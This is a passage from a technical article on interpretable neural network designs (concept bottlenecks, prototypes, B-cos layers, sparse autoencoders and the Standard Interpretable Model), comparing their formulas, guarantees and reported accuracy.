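If setting "football" to 0 lowers the concept part's score for "goal" by 3, it must lower the complete model's score by 3 as well.

The researchers tested these ideas on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They trained an ordinary language model with 4.2 million parameters and four interpretable ones with 4.9 to 9.8 million, all with the same type of backbone. The design of one of the four guarantees isolation, and its training encourages consistency. The table compares perplexity and the average effect of a concept change on the next-token probabilities.

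| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | More than 10 times the ordinary model's | Strong |
| Unconstrained residual | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third of the plain bottleneck's |
| Steerling-like | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | The weakest |
| Isolated residual | The lowest of the four | About twice that of the unconstrained residual |
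| Isolated residual, switched off | Similar to the plain bottleneck's | The same as with the residual on |

The unconstrained residual absorbed most of the concepts' effect, as in the football example, and isolation preserved much more of it. All four models detected concepts accurately, so accurate concept scores are not evidence that the concepts affect the output.

The Steerling-like model is harder to compare with the others because the researchers steered it by adding vectors to early layers, not by changing the concept scores directly. It responded more sharply than the others on another measure, the probability of words associated with a group of concepts. Suppressing a group brought that probability close to zero, and adding the group raised it to about the plain bottleneck's level.

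### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude from this work that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. The experiment supports part of this claim. An unconstrained residual removes much of users' control over the output for no benefit, since the isolated version had lower perplexity and responded more strongly to concept changes.

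But no version of the model is both accurate and fully interpretable. One of the researchers' own conditions for interpretability is that the output must not change unless a concept changes. The isolated model meets this condition only with its residual switched off, and then its perplexity is similar to the plain bottleneck's. With the residual on, two texts with identical concept scores can lead to different predictions, and the model relies on this to write fluently. A tenfold difference in perplexity is about 3.3 bits per token, and most of that information has to come from the residual, in a form readers can't interpret.

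The trade-off therefore remains, but it is between accuracy and the share of the output that a person can read. Better concepts might reduce it, and 623 concepts is a short list even for simple stories. But Madsen and colleagues used a much longer list for Steerling and still found the residual worth keeping. Most of that model's concepts also have no names.

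## Can one formula describe all the families?

Steerling computes a token's score by adding up contributions from concepts and a residual. Most of the other designs also end in a sum, and it has the general form:

*y* = Σⱼ *θ*ⱼ(*x*) *h*ⱼ(*x*)

Each *h*ⱼ is a unit that a person is meant to read, and *θ*ⱼ is its weight. Either may depend on the input, *x*. A constant, such as *f*₀ in an additive model, is the weight of an extra unit that always equals 1.

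### Deriving the families

Self-explaining networks compute both the units and the weights from the input. Substituting particular units and weights gives the other families. If every weight is 1 and each unit is a curve, *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ), the sum becomes *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …, which is an additive model. If the units are concept scores and the weights are the same for every input, the result is a concept bottleneck with a linear composition map. Replacing the scores with similarities to stored examples gives a prototype network. In a B-cos network, the units are the inputs and the weights come from the matrix *W*(*x*). The last column of the table shows one term from each family's earlier example.

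| Family | Unit, *h*ⱼ | Weight, *θ*ⱼ | One term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Height of a curve | 1 | Two missed payments: 1 × 0.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | Concept score | Fixed number | "Yellow bill", for the yellow-billed cuckoo: 3 × 0.7 |
| Prototype network | Highest similarity to a prototype | Fixed number | Wren's head: 1 × 3.93 |
| B-cos network | Input | Computed from the whole input | First input: 0.357 × 3 |

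Some designs fit the formula less obviously. In a mixture of linear models, which Barbiero includes among the common designs, a network gives each of several linear models a probability of being chosen and weights each model's prediction by that probability. Suppose one model gives "yellow bill" a weight of 3, another gives it a weight of 1, and their probabilities for this photograph are 0.75 and 0.25. The combined weight is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. Another photograph would have different probabilities and so a different combined weight.

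This matters when someone changes a unit. If the weights are fixed, changing *h*ⱼ to *h*ⱼ′ changes the output by exactly *θ*ⱼ(*h*ⱼ′ − *h*ⱼ). If the weights depend on the input, a change to the input can alter all of them, which adds a further amount:

Σᵢ (*θ*ᵢ(*x*′) − *θ*ᵢ(*x*)) *h*ᵢ(*x*′)

This further amount is why a B-cos network's contributions don't predict the effect of changing a pixel.

Self-explaining networks, B-cos networks and attention all constrain the weights. Ji and colleagues also list designs that limit the total size of the weights, and others that give exactly *K* features a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Without some constraint, almost any network would fit the formula.

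The formula requires so little that both sparse and dense transformers fit it. Their last layer multiplies the final channels by fixed weights to score each token, so the channels can serve as *h*ⱼ and the weights as *θ*ⱼ. This substitution leaves out the sparse connections in a sparse transformer's earlier layers, which are the part that people read.

The framework of Kůr and colleagues is just as permissive. They define a concept as any function that turns an input into a number between 0 and 1. An existing network counts as a concept embedding model if we treat each neuron as a concept and convert its activity to that range, even if no one can say what the neurons respond to.

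### One diagram for two designs

The general formula also does not show how a network computes its units. In August 2026, Barbiero proposed a notation that does, adapted from diagrams by the physicist Roger Penrose. It describes operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as lists and tables. Each tensor is drawn as a circle with one line, or leg, per dimension, so a list has one leg and a table has two. Joining two legs means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The remaining legs are the dimensions of the result.

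For example, joining the list (2, 1) to a table with columns (1, 3) and (2, −1) gives a list of two numbers:

2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5

2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3

Each such diagram corresponds to one line of code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

A concept bottleneck and a sparse encoder, the first half of a sparse autoencoder, both combine the list of features, *z*, with a table of weights and pass the result through an activation function. Barbiero points out that the tensor operation is identical, and that the designs differ in their training loss and in what the units mean. The bottleneck's loss compares each unit with a human label. The sparse encoder has no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what its units respond to. If both had the same weights and activation function, they would produce the same numbers, and a reader could not tell from the diagram or the code which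 numbers had names that people had checked.

Prototypes need what Barbiero calls a genuinely different operation, because the network compares *z* with every stored example. But the difference can be small. If *z* and a prototype *p* both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2(*z* · *p*), which is the bottleneck's operation followed by a subtraction. The two designs still look quite different to a reader, since one shows a named concept and the other a photograph.

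The notation is more useful for following a complicated model. Barbiero's diagram of Steerling-8B corresponds to 33 lines of code and makes the model's residual pathway easy to see. Near the end, the program subtracts the concept contributions from the features and then adds them back, so the residual offsets errors in the concept scores. The diagrams are exact for multiplication and addition, but steps such as keeping only the highest-scoring concepts need extra symbols. Diagrams of large models also soon become unwieldy.

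### The three premises of the Standard Interpretable Model

A theory of when units mean something to a person has to include the person. Barbiero and colleagues do this in the Standard Interpretable Model, which they published in June 2026 and revised in November. They borrow the concept of symmetry from physics, where it means that something stays the same under a particular change. For instance, a sphere's gravitational field is the same from every angle.

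The researchers start with a user who has a fixed vocabulary, a meaning for each word and limited time. They state three premises about what this user can understand and express each as a symmetry. They then turn each symmetry into a constraint, a quantity that equals zero when the symmetry holds. Designers can add this quantity to the training error as a penalty, or build a network whose structure satisfies the constraint. In the researchers' controlled tests, penalties enforced the symmetries only approximately, and only on inputs like the training data.

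**The model's concepts must agree with the user's.** If the user thinks that a ball is rounder than a book, the model's score for "round" must be higher for the ball. For each pair of objects that the user ranks differently, the constraint penalises the model if its scores don't follow the user's order. Scores of 0.7 for the ball and 0.2 for the book satisfy it, and so do 0.9 and 0.8. Ordinary concept bottlenecks use a stricter constraint, which trains each score to match a label. Barbiero and colleagues argue that this is needlessly strict and lowers accuracy when the labels are noisy or incomplete.

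They also show how to build agreement into a network. Suppose the ball's features are (2, 3) and the book's are (1, 0). Subtracting the book's features from the ball's gives (1, 3), a direction in which roundness increases. Their formula turns this into the score 0.1*z*₁ + 0.3*z*₂, which is 1.1 for the ball and 0.1 for the book. With more pairs, they use the formula to look for one direction that puts every pair in the right order. But this fixes the order only for the examples used to build the score. For example, a box with features (11, 1) would score 1.4 and count as rounder than the ball.

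**Outputs depend only on concepts.** A change to the input that leaves every concept score the same must also leave the output the same. The constraint compares the directions in which the output changes with those in which the concepts change. With one output and one concept, the violation is 1 − cos² of the angle between the two directions. For example, if the concept equals *z*₁ and the output is 3*z*₁ + 4*z*₂, the cosine is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 and the violation is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the output were 3*z*₁, the violation would be 0. A network satisfies this constraint by design if its composition map receives only the concept scores.

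**Concepts combine in ways the user can follow.** The user chooses a type of function, which the theory describes by a transformation that leaves functions of that type unchanged. For linear functions, the transformation replaces the value at each point with the average of the values equally far on either side. With 3*c*, the values at 4 and 6 are 12 and 18, and their average, 15, is the value at 5. With *c*², the average is 26 but the value at 5 is 25, so *c*² is not linear. The corresponding constraint is that the second derivative, which measures curvature, is zero. A user who prefers decision trees can instead ask for functions that stay constant within fixed ranges.

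This last constraint applies only to changes in the concepts while everything else stays the same. If colour isn't one of the concepts, the model may use one line for red apples and another for green ones:

*f* = *θ*₁(*u*) *c* + *θ*₀(*u*)

Here *u* stands for whatever the concepts leave out. The weights in the general formula vary with *u*, so self-explaining networks can satisfy the constraint. If the output must depend only on the concepts, *u* drops out and the weights become fixed, as in a linear concept bottleneck.

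Barbiero and colleagues say it is unclear whether their list of three premises is complete. *Position* (2026), an earlier paper that lists Barbiero as its contact, proposed four symmetries.

### How the theory rates each family

Barbiero and colleagues rate about 50 methods. In the selection below, "yes" means the architecture guarantees the property, "partly" means training encourages it or the design achieves it only in part, and "no" means the design doesn't address it.

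| Design | Concepts agree with the user's | Outputs depend only on concepts | User can follow the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | No | No | No |
| Self-explaining network | Not by default | No | Yes |
| ProtoPNet | Not by default, but possible after training | Yes | Yes |
| Concept bottleneck | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Concept embedding model | Partly | No | No |
| Steerling-8B | Partly | Yes | Yes |
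| Weight-sparse transformer | No | No | No |

The additive model's ratings look odd, since its curves are among the easiest explanations to read. Barbiero and colleagues reason that the model needs inputs that are already meaningful to the user, and nothing in its design ensures that they are. The other two properties refer to concepts, so they fail as well. This is fair for pixels, but age and blood pressure are already meaningful to a doctor. The ratings show what a design guarantees for any kind of input, which can differ greatly from how readable it is in a particular case.

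Steerling's "yes" for dependence is also surprising, because residual pathways normally break this property, and the researchers rate a bottleneck with an unconstrained residual "no". The rating makes sense only for Steerling's concept part on its own, and the same is true of the "yes" for the isolated model from their TinyStories experiment.

The reason given for weight-sparse transformers is that sparsity restricts how a model computes but not what its parts mean. The comparison doesn't include B-cos networks or KANs.

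Whether two designs belong together depends partly on which general theory one chooses. Kůr and colleagues put ProtoPNet in the same class as concept embedding models, because its composition map receives similarities that can exceed 1, and they class ProtoTree and PIPNet as bottlenecks. In the table above, however, ProtoPNet and the concept embedding model have opposite ratings for two of the three properties.

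### From shared form to shared interpretability

If designs with the same form were equally interpretable, renaming their units would make no difference. Suppose someone swaps the names "yellow bill" and "brown back" in the cuckoo network. All the numbers stay the same, so the network still gives the yellow-billed cuckoo a probability of 79%. The birdwatcher again sees that the bill is black and sets the score labelled "yellow bill" to 0. But that score now measures the brown back:

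Yellow-billed: 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.9

Black-billed: 3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.6

Both totals fall by 0.9, and the probability stays at 79%. With the right names, the same correction changed the answer to the black-billed cuckoo. The formula is intact, but the explanation is wrong and corrections based on it no longer work.

The Standard Interpretable Model has a good answer to this objection, because swapped names violate its agreement premise. A black-billed bird with a brown back would score higher for "yellow bill" than a yellow-billed bird with a pale back, and the user would rank them the other way round. This defends the theory as a definition of interpretability. It also means that the guarantee comes from examples that people have ranked or labelled, because no property of the sum could provide it. The swap would go unnoticed if the yellow-billed birds in those examples were exactly the ones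 with brown backs. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they compare builds agreement into its architecture, and that doing so efficiently at scale is an open problem.

Leakage is harder for the theory to exclude. In the earlier example, a network gave crows 0.83 and ravens 0.81 for "black wings" and used the difference to tell them apart. The user considers the wings equally black, so the agreement constraint doesn't apply to this pair, and it holds overall as long as birds with pale wings score lower. The answer depends only on the concept score, through the linear function 1,000 × (score − 0.82). The network therefore meets all three constraints even though its explanation is useless.

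Because the theory lets each user choose their own premises, a user can address this by adding one that requires equal scores for objects they judge equal. A yes-or-no concept would then have only two possible scores, as in a bottleneck with hard concepts. In the TinyStories experiment, Barbiero and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the composition map on the true concept labels, a step that is not part of the three constraints.

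Another problem is that the third constraint doesn't depend on the number of terms. A weighted sum of all 33,732 of Steerling's named concepts has no curvature, so it satisfies the linear version of the constraint, but reading the contributions for a single token at one per second would take more than nine hours.

Barbiero and colleagues can reply that their premise is about what a particular user can follow, so someone who can handle only ten concepts should choose a stricter condition. One condition they list requires that changing a given concept has no effect on the output. That condition alone would still allow any function of the remaining concepts, including a deep network, so the user would also have to require linearity. Barbiero and colleagues also reject the idea that interpretability always requires few units.

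The reply is consistent, but it leaves the most practical question, how many concepts a person can follow, to the user. Barbiero and colleagues agree that choosing premises requires user studies, but say that checking a model against the chosen constraints does not. A model can therefore pass the formal test even if no one has shown that it helps a reader.

### What a common formula establishes

A common formula does make parts comparable, and it can support proofs about all of them at once. Kůr and colleagues consider methods that turn a network's internal features into concepts and then rebuild the features from them. They prove that:

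smallest possible error using the concepts ≤ error using the rebuilt features ≤ *L* × rebuilding error

*L* limits how much the rest of the network can magnify a change in the features. If the rebuilding error is 0.1 and *L* is 5, predictions from the rebuilt features differ from the original ones by a root-mean-square average of at most 0.5. The proof holds for any way of learning the concepts, even if someone shuffled their names. It is useful for judging how much information the concepts preserve, but it doesn't establish what they mean.

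Because the designs share a form, they can also share code. Barbiero and colleagues have released a library, PyTorch Concepts, in which one type of component computes concepts from features and another computes predictions from concepts. It provides each of the three constraints as a function that can be used as a penalty during training or to measure a finished model. The library includes a concept bottleneck, a concept embedding model and a version of Steerling, and the same commands can set a concept to its true value, a constant or a random draw. Researchers can therefore swap one design for another with little programming, but only tests of substitution can show whether the new one works as well.

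The formulas also make vague disagreements more precise. When an interpretable model is less accurate than an opaque one, the loss can come from the concept list or from the way the model combines the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues separate these with an inequality about information, measured in bits:

*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*)

From left to right, the terms are the information about the correct answer in the model's prediction, in the concepts and in the internal features. In the earlier two-lamp example, the answer was whether exactly one lamp was on. If all four situations are equally likely, the two lamp concepts contain the full 1 bit of information about the answer. But the best linear model of the two concepts predicts 50% in every situation, so its prediction contains 0 bits. The model could answer correctly if it were also allowed to multiply the two scores,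 but adding more lamps to the concept list would not help it.

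## Parts of one design used inside another

If most designs compute a weighted sum of readable units, designers should be able to use a part from one family in another. Several teams have done this with B-cos layers, prototypes and composition maps. The combined networks usually predict about as well as the original designs, but a transferred part doesn't always keep the guarantee it had in its original network.

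### Converting trained networks to B-cos form

B-cos layers allow a network's output to be split exactly into contributions from each pixel. Böhle and colleagues used them in convolutional networks and vision transformers, but trained every network from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for the largest models. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead converts networks that are already trained to B-cos networks.

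An ordinary layer is almost a B-cos layer with B = 1, so the first steps of converting a network don't change its predictions. For example, B-cos networks read six colour values per pixel: red, green, blue and their opposites. After the usual centring, the opposite of a value *s* is −*s*. A weight *w* on red can therefore become *w*/2 on red and −*w*/2 on its opposite, which still gives *ws* in total. The next two steps, setting B to 2 and removing all the biases, do change the predictions, so the researchers retrain the network on ImageNet to recover its accuracy.

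The table shows 7 of the 12 converted networks. The last column compares the length of training for a B-cos network trained from scratch with the retraining a converted network needed to match it.

| Network | Original accuracy | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 3.1 times |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 2.0 times |
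| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0 times |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0 times |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9.0 times |
| Vision transformer, base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 1.6 times |
| Vision transformer, large, with convolutional layers first | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | None |

Across all 12 networks, the converted versions were on average 2.5 points more accurate than those trained from scratch. Ten reached the accuracy of their from-scratch versions, 5.2 times faster on average, but the two largest transformers with convolutional layers never did. The speed-up excludes the time spent training the original network, which is fair only if a trained network already exists. Five converted networks were more accurate than their originals, but they also had extra training, so the B-cos layers may not be the reason. The ResNet-50 with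 the newer weights, the most accurate of the originals, lost 3.6 points when converted.

Removing the biases was essential for good explanations, though it barely changed accuracy. A converted ResNet-18 was 71.2% accurate with biases and 71.5% accurate without them. In the grid test, which measures how much of the explanation falls on the right photograph, it scored 47.2% with biases and 87.6% without them.

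Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The contributions were scattered across the picture when they explained the match between a text and the whole image, but picked out the object when they explained only the best-matching position in the last layer. Both explanations are exact and calculated in the same way, so the choice of what to explain also affects how readable the result is.

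### B-cos layers under stored examples

ProtoPNet's boxes often leave out pixels that affect the similarity score. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, avoid this by placing a B-cos backbone under a set of stored examples. Their network turns each image into one list of numbers and compares it with the lists for a few training images from each class:

class score = *b* + Σ similarity ÷ *τ*

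Here *τ* is a scaling constant and *b* is a fixed number. The network computes every similarity with B-cos operations, so each one splits exactly into pixel contributions. The same calculation on a stored image shows which of its pixels produced the stored list. Only *b* can't be attributed to any pixel, but it is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect how the classes rank.

Wolf and colleagues prove that the explanations meet six formal conditions and report competitive accuracy on dog breeds, everyday objects and medical images. In early versions, the corners of the image needlessly lowered the similarity scores, but a larger *τ* reduced this effect.

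The exact pixel map replaces ProtoPNet's unreliable box, but the network no longer compares parts. A reader sees two highlighted images and has to work out which parts correspond. The network's measure of similarity can also differ from a person's. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* points out that showing a network uses the right object doesn't show that it uses information people can understand.

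### FaCT: B-cos layers under learned concepts

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, combine B-cos layers with a sparse autoencoder. They keep a trained B-cos network fixed and insert the autoencoder at a chosen layer:

1. The encoder turns the features at each position into scores for 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and keeps only the highest few, usually 16 or 32.
2. The decoder rebuilds the features from these scores.
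3. The remaining layers receive only the rebuilt features.

The model therefore uses the concepts to compute its output. This isn't true of every design that uses a sparse autoencoder. Hill and colleagues use one to find sub-concepts, such as "contains onions", and to label training images with them. They then train a new model on those labels, and it runs without the autoencoder.

In FaCT, the pixel contributions add up to each concept's score, and the concept contributions add up to each class score. Both sums require an autoencoder without biases. Suppose the encoder gives weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to two features with values of 2 and 1. The features contribute 1.0 and 0.3, so the concept's score is 1.3. If the encoder also added a bias of 0.7, the score would be 2.0, but 35% of it would not come from any feature or pixel. Similarly, a bias in the decoder would add something to the rebuilt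 features even if every concept were at zero, so part of the class score would not come from any concept. The encoder can keep its ReLU because it only multiplies each number by 0 or 1.

Removing the biases causes a few concepts in some layers to be active in every image. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average features, so the network seems to have rebuilt a kind of bias as a concept. The sums are still exact, but a concept that is always present gives little information about any particular image. Deleting just a few of these concepts sharply reduced accuracy.

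FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% below that of the B-cos networks it was built on. To test whether each concept responds to similar things in different images, the researchers compared the regions it highlighted, using features from DINOv2, a separate image model. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels, on a scale where random regions score 0. The researchers also deleted concepts in order of their calculated contributions. The class score fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by two standard post-hoc measures of importance, even when they kept the always-active concepts.

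The researchers also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the B-cos channels. Adding the pixel maps to the example images raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. But the plotted comparison covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when other people rate the same concepts, so the true benefit may be smaller.

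Nobody names FaCT's concepts in advance, and some got low ratings even with the maps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee interpretable concepts. B-cos layers can show exactly which pixels activated a concept, but they can't ensure those pixels have anything recognisable in common.

### Prototypes that show what a concept means

An ordinary concept bottleneck gives a score for "blond hair" without showing what the network counts as blond hair. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) attaches pictures to the concepts. A segmentation model cuts the image into parts, such as the hair or the mouth. The network then estimates which stored prototype each part resembles. Every prototype has a picture and a list of concept probabilities, and the network uses that list to assign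 concepts to the part.

Suppose a part matches one prototype with a probability of 0.8 and another with a probability of 0.2, and that these prototypes have "blond hair" at 0.95 and 0.10. The part's score is:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

The network rounds this score to a yes and passes only rounded scores to the composition map. The table compares the design with three others. The digit task is to add two handwritten digits. The rule-based model chooses from a set of learned rules, and the concept bottleneck uses a small neural network instead of a linear layer to combine its concepts. Concept accuracy weights present and absent concepts equally.

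| Model | Digits: concepts | Digits: answer | Faces: concepts | Faces: answer | Birds: concepts | Birds: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 99.2% | – | 84.7% | – | 64.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 99.2% | 99.6% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 89.9% | 63.6% |
| Rule-based model | 99.0% | 99.2% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 88.2% | 63.0% |
| Prototype-grounded model | 99.2% | 99.7% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 63.4% |

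The prototypes reduce accuracy only slightly, except on faces. They also allow a new kind of repair, in which wrong prototypes are deleted or relabelled. The digit model was trained with some wrong concept labels, so some of its prototypes paired a picture of one digit with the name of another. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. In an ordinary bottleneck, the same errors would be spread over thousands of weights.

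Two features of the design keep the pictures faithful to the prototypes. Halfway through training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest real image part. The network also re-encodes the prototype's picture and uses only the result, so the prototype can't contain information that isn't in the picture. The picture may still contain details that people overlook, such as the compression that caused errors in ProtoPNet.

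The model has weaknesses from both of the designs it combines, though in milder forms. An opaque encoder still determines which prototype a part resembles, so a wrong match can give the part the wrong concepts even if every entry in the table is correct. Colamonaco and colleagues show examples in which the concepts are easy to see, but these examples don't test whether people agree with the matches. Like other bottlenecks, the model needs concept labels, and rounding the scores reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out. The segmentation model is also opaque. For birds, the researchers treated the whole photograph as one part, so a prototype can show a yellow-billed bird but not that "yellow bill" refers to the bill.

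### Class templates over concept scores

Prototypes can also come after the concepts. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, give each class a template that lists every concept as present (1) or absent (0). The network chooses the class whose template is closest to the concept scores. This is their example for one class:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
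|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept score | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to a distance of 1.4, and more than a third of it comes from concept 7, which should have been absent.

This looks quite different from a linear layer but is a special case of one. For a concept that should be absent, the difference is the score itself, and for one that should be present, it is 1 minus the score. Choosing the smallest distance is therefore the same as choosing the largest value of:

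(scores of expected concepts) − (scores of unexpected concepts) − (number of expected concepts)

In the example, this is 3.4 − 0.8 − 4 = −1.4. The template is a linear composition map whose weights can only be 1 or −1.

Unsurprisingly, then, templates were almost as accurate as logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier. They scored 76.0% against 76.5% on birds, 64.8% against 66.3% on skin lesions and 99.0% against 99.2% on everyday objects. Templates were more accurate than logistic regression when the researchers added errors to the concept scores, probably because no single concept can have a large weight. For the same reason, fixing a wrong answer meant correcting slightly more concepts.

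The templates compare named concepts instead of opaque features, so they avoid the main weakness of prototype networks. But they still share the main weakness of bottlenecks, since a template for "black wings" can't be more reliable than the score for "black wings". Their small weights restrict leakage, though, because a template can't magnify a tiny difference between the scores of crows and ravens.

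The distance also measures uncertainty. The network can reject an image that is too far from every template, using a threshold meant to keep the correct class among the accepted classes 95% of the time. It rejected 53% of bird images, so it can't have met that target. Logistic regression with a similar threshold rejected 30% and also missed the target. The method assumes that the images used to set the threshold resemble the test images, and on birds the network was much less accurate on test images than on training images.

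Zhang and colleagues argue that templates are easier to read than weights because people recognise categories by which features are present. They didn't test this on people. A template has 7 entries for skin lesions but 312 for birds.

### Curves and rules over concept scores

A composition map can also give each concept a curve instead of a weight. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) does this with a single Kolmogorov-Arnold layer. Because this map has no hidden layer, it is an additive model and avoids the unnamed sums that make deeper Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) hard to read.

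The task is to sort news articles into categories using the text and a photograph. With a linear layer, the model was 98.1% accurate, and the same backbone without a bottleneck reached 98.5%, so curves could hardly improve accuracy. The researchers wanted more accurate concept scores and less leakage. Suppose a network has to predict whether a patient needs treatment, and one concept is body temperature. Both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous, which a single weight can't express. Training both parts together lets the network improve its predictions by giving very cold patients a high temperature score, which makes the concept wrong. With a U-shaped curve, the network can predict that these patients need treatment without distorting their temperature scores.

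Moreau and colleagues report that their complete model offers the best trade-off among accuracy, concept detection and leakage. That model also has a training penalty for leakage, so the result can't be attributed to the curves alone.

Curves add nothing for hard yes-or-no concepts. If a curve is 0.2 at "no" and 1.5 at "yes", a constant of 0.2 and a weight of 1.3 give the same results. If the scores are soft, a curve can differ from a straight line only between 0 and 1, where leakage occurs. A curve that rises steeply between 0.81 and 0.83 would separate crows from ravens as well as a large weight does. Curves are therefore most useful for concepts that vary by degree, as in the news model. They also take longer to read, because 50 concepts and 10 classes require 500 curves instead of 500 weights.

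Logical rules can express that exactly one of two lamps is on, which neither weights nor separate curves can do. The rule-based model in Colamonaco and colleagues' comparison, a concept-based memory reasoner, stores learned rules and picks one for each input. Its answers were about as accurate as the concept bottleneck's, but its concept scores were worse, by 5 points on faces. Because that bottleneck used a neural network to combine its concepts, the comparison doesn't show how rules compare with a linear layer.

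People can read the chosen rule but not the reason for choosing it. Suppose one stored rule for the black-billed cuckoo requires a bill that isn't yellow, and another requires a brown back. For a bird with a yellow bill and a brown back, the first rule gives no and the second gives yes, so the choice of rule determines the answer. The component that chooses the rule takes the image as input as well as the concepts, so it is a residual pathway. This violates Barbiero and colleagues' condition for interpretable models, that fixing the concepts should fix the output.

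A linear composition map can have problems too if the encoding map is also linear, as it is in many recent bottlenecks built on vision-language models. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the two maps then combine into a single linear map. For example, if the concepts are *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂, and their weights are 2 and 1, the output is 3*z*₁ + *z*₂. Other weights would produce any other weighted sum of *z*₁ and *z*₂, whatever the concepts were called, so the concept layer doesn't limit what the network can compute. The paper proposes computing the concepts with a small non-linear network instead.

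This diagnosis is right when there are at least as many independent concepts as features. With fewer concepts, the layer still restricts which information passes through. In both cases, changing a concept score by hand changes the output, so the concepts remain part of the computation. A non-linear encoder prevents the collapse but doesn't make the concept names any more accurate.

### Which guarantees survive

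| Part | New host | Guarantee kept | Guarantee lost or missing | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos layers | Trained image networks | Pixel contributions add up to the class score | The original network's predictions | Accuracy, localisation |
| B-cos layers | Stored examples (SIC) | Pixel contributions add up to each similarity | Comparison part by part | Accuracy, quality of explanations on artificial birds |
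| B-cos layers | Learned concepts (FaCT) | Pixels add up to concepts, and concepts to class scores | Recognisable meaning for every concept | Accuracy, consistency, deletion, human ratings |
| Prototypes | Concept bottleneck, before the concepts | Every concept has pictures that people can check and edit | Matches that look right to a person | Accuracy, corrections, editing |
| Class templates | Concept bottleneck, after the concepts | The distance splits exactly by concept | A link to a real training example | Accuracy, rejection, noise, corrections |
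| Curves | Concept bottleneck, after the concepts | Each concept's contribution is visible | One weight per concept | Accuracy, concept detection, leakage |
| Rules with a learned choice | Concept bottleneck, after the concepts | The chosen rule gives the answer | Dependence on concepts alone | In the comparison above, only the accuracy of answers and concepts |

When part of one design is used inside another, the guarantees that still hold are mostly about arithmetic. Contributions still add up if every operation between the part and the output preserves the sum, but a single bias can break this. Guarantees about meaning are harder to transfer because they also depend on labels, training images and human judgement. For example, if a concept layer is copied without its labels, readers can't tell which concept each number represents.

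To show that a part still works after being moved into another design, researchers have to test the property it was meant to provide. Arya and colleagues did this by measuring localisation with and without biases. Accuracy is a poor substitute for such a test. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) fixes a network's concept scores and trains a linear classifier on them alone. The classifier's accuracy measures how much the scores reveal about the bird's species, and both leaked information and correctly named concepts raise it.

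## What it means for two designs to be interchangeable

Two designs are interchangeable if either can replace the other for a stated purpose, with a loss smaller than a margin fixed in advance. This is easy to confuse with two other claims. One is that the designs share a formula, so that one equation describes both. The other is that a part transfers, meaning it keeps its useful property when built into the other design, which can happen without the complete designs being interchangeable.

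Two designs can use the same formula without having interchangeable parts. Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks both compute a weighted sum, but the cuckoo concept bottleneck's weights for concepts such as "yellow bill" would be useless in a prototype network, where they would multiply similarities to a wren's or a sparrow's head.

A component of one design can also work in another without making the designs interchangeable. The B-cos layers in SIC still give the exact contribution of each pixel, but SIC compares whole images, so it can't replace ProtoPNet for a birdwatcher who wants to know which part of a bird matches which part of a stored photograph.

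One model can replace another without sharing its formula or parts. The three-rule model that matched COMPAS's accuracy could replace COMPAS for someone who needs only that accuracy, even though COMPAS's formula is secret.

### Grades of substitution

Whether a replacement is good enough depends on what the user needs to stay the same.

| What stays the same | What to measure | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
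| Predictions | How often both models give the same output for the same input | Someone who uses only the output |
| Answer to the user's question | Whether both explanations give the same reason | Someone who has to justify a decision |
| Response to matching interventions | Whether the same correction has the same effect on both outputs | Someone who corrects the model |
| Benefit to a person | How well people predict outputs or catch errors with each design | Someone who chooses a tool for other people |
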